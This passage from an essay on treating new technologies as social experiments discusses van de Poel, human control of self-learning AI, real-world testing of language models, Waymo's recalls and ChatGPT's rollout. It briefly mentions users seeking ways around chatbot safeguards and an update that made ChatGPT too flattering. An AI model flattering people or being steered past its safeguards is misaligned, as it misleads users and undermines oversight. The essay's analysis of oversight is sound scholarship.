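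Van de Poel can use this to reply that his question is about a particular way of introducing a technology, and that the sixteen conditions make that question specific. Filling three caverns and filling all 63 at once use the same technology, but the two plans differ on condition 5. Someone who asks only whether it is acceptable to store ash in caverns has to give both plans the same answer. Peterson could respond that people can ask the old question about each plan separately. That is true, but they have then moved from judging a technology to judging how someone introduces it, which is much of what van de Poel wanted.

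Peterson (2017) returned to the dispute in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* and criticised three possible motivations for the view. Apart from his criticisms, we can ask whether two of van de Poel's own reasons hold without the word "experiment". The first is that research ethics offers a tested set of principles. But applying those principles to new technologies is justified mainly because people face harms nobody yet understands, and they face those harms whatever the situation is called. The second is that experimenters monitor and learn, but a regulator can require monitoring without using the word. So "experiment" is more useful as a reminder of these duties than as a premise in the argument for them.

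### One verdict or many

The most interesting reason for the view is that it turns a single decision about a technology into a continuing one. Peterson's textbook chapter compares the view with formal assessment of technologies before their introduction, which the United States practised between 1972 and 1995. *Adversarial risks in social experiments with new technologies*, another chapter in van de Poel's co-edited volume, reports the doubt that people may be unable to decide before deployment which technologies are acceptable, which would make it risky to rely on early assessment.

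A hypothetical example shows the value of being able to decide again after a trial. Suppose that full use of a technology has an 80% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 60 units of harm. The expected value is 8 − 12 = −4, so someone who must decide once and for all should reject it. Now suppose people can first try it at a tenth of the scale and will expand only if the trial goes well. In the good case, they gain 1 from the trial and then 10 from full use. In the bad case, they lose 6 and stop. The expected value is 0.8 × 11 − 0.2 × 6 = 7.6, so the trial is worth running.

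But if the harm is too slow to show up in the trial, people will expand in both cases, and the expected value falls to 0.8 × 11 − 0.2 × 66 = −4.4. The expected value is the same if the harm shows up but nobody can stop the expansion. Van de Poel would distrust these probabilities, and he would be right to for an experimental technology. But whatever the probabilities are, deciding again is valuable only if people have learned something relevant by then and can still act on it.

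Peterson could fairly say that this is the old question applied to a better option, "try it, then decide". That seems logically correct, and ordinary cost-benefit reasoning doesn't rule out such an option. In practice the difference is still substantial, because people who expect to decide again must now pay for monitoring, keep an alternative available and agree on who may halt the technology's use. Someone who expects to decide only once has much less reason to do any of this.

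Repeated decisions are also risky because permission to continue for another year is easier to get than permanent permission, and a long run of yearly permissions may lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved at the start. Once a technology is locked in, as biofuels were in the European Union, reviewing the original decision is little better than relying on it.

### How far the word stretches

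If every new technology is an experiment, we learn very little about a technology by calling it one. Van de Poel avoids this problem by excluding familiar designs. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* drops that boundary and treats being experimental as a matter of degree. This does little harm if the obligations shrink with the uncertainty, so that a slightly experimental bridge needs only slightly more monitoring than an old one. But van de Poel offers no scale for this.

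Switching between two senses of the word "experiment" is riskier. Hansson notes that a cook trying a new recipe may call it an experiment without implying anything systematic. He also describes officials using the word just as loosely about something much more dangerous. Israel's transport ministry raised the speed limit on roads between cities from 90 to 100 kilometres per hour in 1993, and to 110 in 1995. The director of the Road Safety Authority called this an "experiment", but it had no study design, no protocol, no principles for evaluating the result and no cut-off point for ending it early. Physicians demanded the kind of ethical review that medical experiments get, but they were ignored, and road deaths rose.

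This was planned as a cautious introduction in two small steps, and the ministry could have reversed it more easily than most technologies can be reversed. Calling it an experiment protected nobody, because the officials who did so took on none of the duties that go with running one.

Calling a new technology an experiment may also put people off. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019) reports robust evidence, from 16 studies with 5,873 participants, that people object to these experiments even when they accept similar policies that haven't been tested. If so, a carefully monitored launch could meet more resistance than a careless one. The blog Data Colada offers a simpler explanation. If 30% of people cannot have milk and another 30% cannot have peanuts, then 60% will object to an experiment that might give them either, even if none of them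 dislikes experiments. Van de Poel's experiments usually involve one technology rather than two rival treatments, so this dispute doesn't settle how people would react to his use of the word.

### Danaher's doubts

In a March 2016 blog post, the legal scholar John Danaher found van de Poel's framework appealing but raised two practical doubts about it. He asked why regulators would have insisted on a decade of trials for a revolutionary cancer drug but nothing similar for the iPhone in 2007. He also asked whether, if van de Poel's list of conditions is not a checklist, some conditions are essential to any legitimate experiment and people may discard others for the sake of social progress.

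Van de Poel has to say that no condition is strictly essential, since all sixteen are prima facie obligations. Kroes's requirement of an intention to learn suggests that a few come closer to being essential. Without monitoring, clear responsibilities and someone able and willing to change course, people can't learn from a technology's introduction or act on what they learn. The introduction then stops being an experiment in any useful sense, and its defenders can no longer justify it by appealing to learning. These conditions therefore seem to be the last ones to give up, though they are not the most important morally, since a well-monitored experiment can still be cruel or unfair.

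Danaher also doubts that the framework would ever be adopted in digital markets. He writes that people have effectively let the market determine which digital products are legitimate, and that an incremental approach would require a major cultural and political shift. He saw that shift happening for self-driving cars, perhaps because their risks were more obvious to the developers, but was less sure about the next social networking app or virtual reality headset.

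This kind of resistance does not always last. Hansson recounts that medical authorities often resisted the results of early clinical trials. Trials became the established way of choosing treatments only well into the twentieth century. But a drug company runs most of its trials before it has any sales of the drug to lose, whereas van de Poel would ask a software company to limit or withdraw a product that is already making money.

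## What does the view ask of AI systems in public use?

Unlike drugs, some AI systems keep changing as people use them. Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, argues that this makes AI harder to control than older technologies. He wants people to limit how such systems may change, and to treat both their introduction and their later evolution as an experiment.

### Why self-learning systems are harder to control

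Van de Poel describes AI systems as socio-technical systems that also include artificial agents. These agents adapt their behaviour to signals from their surroundings without human interference. What an AI system encounters in use can therefore change it in ways its designers may have neither intended nor foreseen.

Van de Poel attributes unintended consequences to three broad causes. Developers may have failed to take due care, they may have lacked knowledge that nobody could reasonably have had (ignorance), or the outcome may have depended on later events and choices (indeterminacy). Designing an AI system for values such as fairness is mostly a way of taking more care. Van de Poel supports it, but he thinks AI is more subject than other technologies to ignorance and indeterminacy, which careful design does not remove. A system may even adapt in ways that undo the values its designers built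 into it.

Some researchers in machine ethics want to build artificial moral agents, systems that can reason morally and so keep their own development within moral limits. Van de Poel objects that people don't yet fully understand what human moral capabilities consist of, so artificial ones are a long way off. He adds that if responsible AI required them, there would be good reason for a moratorium on AI. He also thinks moral agents would have unforeseen effects like any other system, and perhaps more of them. Engineers who try to give a system better control over its environment tend to make it more complex and tightly coupled, and therefore more vulnerable to unexpected events.

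The point about unforeseen effects applies to his own proposal too, so it can't settle the matter. He admits that human control reduces neither ignorance nor indeterminacy. The advantage of human control is that people can correct a system after a surprise without relying on the system to detect that it has gone wrong.

Van de Poel thinks it is unrealistic, at least for the foreseeable future, that AI will surpass people and take over. Readers who take that worry more seriously have even more reason to want systems that people can correct.

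### Meta-values

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about military drones, where it means that people should make any decision to kill, with adequate information and time to reflect. Van de Poel applies the idea to how an AI system evolves. He calls the values needed for such control "meta-values" and suggests reversibility, adaptability, accountability and transparency. In his conclusion, he lists monitorability instead of transparency.

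People would watch how a system changes and step in if necessary. The system would store earlier versions of itself so that people could restore one. They would also need to be able to find out how and why the system went wrong, both to choose the right version and to keep it from going wrong the same way again.

Van de Poel asks for less than Bergen did. He wants people to be able to reverse the system's evolution, but thinks it unrealistic to demand that they also be able to reverse all its consequences. A hospital that restores last month's version of a diagnostic program still has to find the patients the newer version misjudged, so his earlier condition about reversing or compensating harm is still needed.

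He leaves harm and fairness off the list because what counts as harmful or fair depends on context and may change. He wants designers to deal with those values system by system, but to build in the meta-values as hard constraints that the system cannot change or lose as it adapts. Engineers can probably do this for the storage of old versions, but it is hard to see how they could do it for accountability, which requires a person or organisation to answer for what happened. Accountability seems to depend mainly on the new rules and institutions for responsible experimenting that van de Poel also calls for.

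Van de Poel wants designers to leave room for people to intervene deliberately in a system, which he calls human indeterminacy. Engineers often try to remove it. For example, a chain saw might be designed to run only while the user presses both the rear handle and a lock-out switch, which keeps both hands away from the chain. Van de Poel accepts this design because the added safety outweighs the lost freedom. But he thinks AI systems need some openness, since without it nobody could respond to surprises or use a system according to priorities other than the designers'. He concedes that openness may increase misuse, but thinks this is sometimes acceptable.

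Many AI products fit van de Poel's picture of self-learning only loosely. A company typically trains a model, releases it and later replaces it with a new version, so the company makes most of the changes. It can easily keep the old version, which makes the changes easier to reverse. But the meta-values then have to apply to the company at least as much as to the software.

### What real-world testing teaches

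Joost Mollen, who also works at Delft, studies deliberate tests of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in the settings where they are used. In *LLMs beyond the lab* (2025), he says he is not concerned with the wider idea of technology as a social experiment, but he sorts the ethical issues under the same four principles that van de Poel took from medical ethics.

Mollen begins with the limits of benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to score a model in the laboratory. A benchmark may miss abilities that nobody thought to test for, and good scores may not carry over to a school or an office. A benchmark for fairness may not measure fairness, and testing a model in isolation can't show its effects on society, such as lost jobs. These problems are worse for language models because they are opaque and larger models may do things that smaller ones could not. Researchers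 dispute whether such abilities are "emergent", but Mollen's argument requires only that nobody knows a model's full range of abilities.

Real-world tests can fill some of these gaps. New York City's public schools tested how language models could help with tasks such as lesson planning, and the US Department of Defense compared five models on tasks such as finding internal information faster. Such trials show how well a model works in a particular setting and whether another model would work better there. An organisation can also find out what protocols it needs, and may discover harm to people's rights before a wider release. These lessons are close to what van de Poel calls learning about impacts, institutional learning and normative learning.

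Mollen is less hopeful than van de Poel about what people can do with the lessons. He argues that engineers can redesign a toaster or a car to remove a particular hazard, but cannot straightforwardly modify a language model after one bad outcome. At best, he thinks, monitoring might lead to a recall. This seems too pessimistic, since developers can retrain a model, filter its answers or restrict its uses, though none of these guarantees that the fault won't return in another form. But many organisations that run trials can do less. A school that pays for access to a company's model can decide only whether and how to use it.

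The people affected may not know that a test is under way. Mollen asks how those who do know could meaningfully opt out at their workplace or in a government office. Researchers may be unable to tell whom they have harmed, in which case they can't compensate them.

Companies also keep much of what they learn. As AI research has moved from universities into private firms, they have gained more power to choose which questions to study, and they may withhold data that others need to check the answers. Even when a public body runs its own trial, the supplier may benefit most, and the public body may end up locked in to the supplier's product.

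Research ethics does little to prevent this, because its rules mostly bind universities and publicly funded research. In *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, Mollen (2024) points out that a company can run an experiment on thousands of customers without the ethical review a university scientist would need. Police forces may also escape review, and he cites Amnesty International's criticism of Dutch experiments with predictive policing. He wants the same demands to apply to everyone who does such research. That would close one gap, but a company could still release a product without calling it research.

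### Technologies that people attack

The openness that van de Poel wants can also help people with bad intentions. Pieters, Hadžiosmanović and Dechesne (2015), in *Security-by-Experiment*, observe that work on social experiments had dealt mostly with accidents and had neglected attackers. Accidents happen with some probability, whereas attackers look for the weakest point and aim at it.

Dutch municipalities had used electronic voting machines since the early 1990s without re-evaluating the risks. In 2006 a pressure group showed that anyone with access to a machine could easily replace the chips that held the counting program. More or less by accident, the group also showed that a radio antenna could pick up a voter's choice. The Netherlands went back to paper voting. Years of apparently normal elections had been poor evidence that the machines were secure, because nobody running the elections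 had tried to cheat as a test.

Pieters and colleagues draw several lessons for the conditions:

- Scaling up: a larger system attracts more attackers, so a quiet pilot proves little about full-scale use.
- Monitoring: someone has to play the attacker. Companies can hire testers to break in, pay outsiders who report flaws, or set up decoys and watch who attacks them.
- Informing people: staff who know that a fake attack is coming will be more careful than usual, which spoils the test. Testers can explain themselves afterwards, but this doesn't settle what to tell people when real attackers may join in.
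- Learning: attackers learn from the experiment too, so its designers should try to minimise what they can learn.

Publishing results might have spared many people from dioxin, but it conflicts with the advice on learning. Computer security has a compromise called responsible disclosure, in which researchers tell the maker about a flaw and publish only after the maker has had time to respond. Dutch researchers did this in 2008 with the chip in the national public transport card. The chip's maker asked a court to prohibit publication and lost.

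Some chatbot users will look for ways around the safeguards, and a trial with a thousand well-meaning testers reveals little about how the chatbot will respond to them. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, nobody can recall the copies, so the release fails van de Poel's condition that someone must be able to stop the experiment.

### Driverless taxis

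Van de Poel did not make the judgements about Waymo and ChatGPT that follow, but they apply his conditions. They depend on who monitors the experiment, who can stop it, who approved it and who can withdraw from it.

Monitoring is of limited use to society if only one company learns from it. Stilgoe's *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* examines the death of Joshua Brown in Florida in May 2016. Brown's Tesla was steering itself with the company's Autopilot software when it hit a truck crossing the road. Tesla said Autopilot was in a "public beta phase", meaning customers were using a trial version. Federal investigators learned from the company's data how fast the car was going and how rarely Brown had touched the wheel. They could establish that the car had failed to detect the truck, but not why.

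Tesla pools data from its cars to improve the whole fleet, but Stilgoe objects that the company keeps the lessons largely private. Official reporting also left out most of the experiment. Tesla's report to California for 2016 covered four test cars that had driven 550 miles, but by the end of that year Tesla counted more than a billion miles driven by customers on Autopilot. Stilgoe wants companies to share data, and the crash investigators recommended the same so that manufacturers would not each have to learn the same lessons.

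Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis and began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that incidents in May 2026 led to a first restriction and a nationwide pause. The next month, nearly 4,000 cars were recalled because of the risk that they would drive into construction zones, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars kept entering closed lanes. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its other markets.

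Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they covered all 4,488 of its vehicles and concerned closed freeway lanes and cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

Waymo does much of the monitoring, but regulators examine the incidents and the public can see many of them. The department could also stop the risky part of the experiment. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, explains that the department added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit but still let the cars use ordinary streets. Kroes doubts that anyone controls a socio-technical system from outside, but here partial control was enough to stop the risky part.

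Repairing the cars has been harder than stopping them. The corrective measures after May did not fix the fault, so Mollen's doubts about redesigning language models seem to extend to cars that run on machine learning. It is less clear whether a later repair also failed. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports from the federal recall notice that Waymo updated its software on 6 November and that three cars entered closed lanes a few days later. Sataua, citing the California department, says that three cars entered a closure on 5 November. If these are the same three cars, the update may have come a day too late to prevent the incident.

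A public body, the California department, approved the experiment by issuing the permit, though no elected assembly voted on it. Passengers can withdraw by taking another taxi, but a road worker in a closed lane never chose to take part and can hardly withdraw without changing jobs.

The expected benefits are substantial. Waymo says that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. Independent evidence also shows lower crash rates. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, a study of roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Insurance Institute for Highway Safety figures reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) show crash rates 76% lower in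 Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. This variation is a good reason to expand city by city.

Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so it is hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. An average over all roads is also a poor guide to what a car will do in a closed freeway lane. So it seems reasonable to let Waymo continue on city streets and keep it off freeways until it can show that its cars recognise closures. California decided roughly this, which it could not have done with a single verdict on driverless cars.

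### ChatGPT

OpenAI's argument for gradual release is close to van de Poel's case for incrementalism. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company argued that it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its systems, so it had to learn from real use. It also argued that society needed time to adjust to more capable AI.

OpenAI has released more capable models in steps, but the number of people using them has grown very fast. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users for the company as a whole. Growth this fast is hard to reconcile with van de Poel's condition on scaling up. If pupils who rely on chatbots learn to reason less well, and this takes ten years to show,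 small steps in capability would not protect the pupils of those ten years.

OpenAI is in the best position to monitor ChatGPT's effects, because it holds the records of how people use it. Teachers and doctors may notice effects that those records don't show, but each sees only a small share of them. Problems with ChatGPT are also harder for the public to see than a driverless taxi stuck in a construction zone, which any passer-by can film.

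OpenAI can reverse a particular change to ChatGPT quickly. In April 2025 it withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the update had made ChatGPT too flattering. Van de Poel asks for this kind of reversibility, though withdrawing the update could not undo any decisions people had made because of the flattery. Stopping the whole service would be much harder now that so many people and businesses rely on it.

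ChatGPT does worst on approval. OpenAI did not need a permit like Waymo's before releasing it. Hundreds of millions of people have chosen to use it, which counts as approval to some extent, but they chose only for themselves, and van de Poel's collective consent is supposed to cover everyone affected. An employee whose firm adopts the system, or a pupil whose teacher marks essays with it, cannot opt out as easily as a user can close an account.

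### Consent before release and after it

The European Union's AI Act gives people in a test stronger rights than it gives people affected by the finished product. Its strictest general rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. According to Mollen, a developer testing such a system in real-world conditions outside a regulatory sandbox (a trial scheme that authorities supervise) must obtain informed consent, protect vulnerable people and delete the personal data of anyone who withdraws. The developer must also register a plan stating the test's aims and duration and submit it to the authorities.

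As adopted in 2024, the Act limits such a test to six months, extendable by six more, and requires that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Law enforcement tests do not need the subjects' consent if asking for it would prevent the test, but the test must then have no negative effect on them.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must monitor it throughout its life once it is on the market, report serious malfunctions, and correct or withdraw it if necessary. Job applicants can refuse to take part in a trial of such a system before its release. After release, an employer that uses it to help choose staff must tell applicants, but the Act does not require their consent.

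This difference can be defended, because by then the provider has had to check the system against the Act's requirements, and asking for everyone's consent would bring back the vetoes that van de Poel wanted to avoid. But if the experiment continues after release, as he argues, something should replace the consent that people lose. Elected bodies did approve the Act, which is a general form of collective consent, but they didn't approve any particular system, and the people affected have little say in whether its use continues.

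Many of the protections that apply after release have also not yet taken effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Until then, companies can put such systems into use and entrench them.

The testing rules would do little for the people affected by driverless taxis or ChatGPT. The Act leaves cars mostly to EU vehicle law, and a general chatbot counts as high-risk only if a company offers it for one of the listed uses. Developers of the most powerful general models must separately assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they do not have to ask the public before a release.
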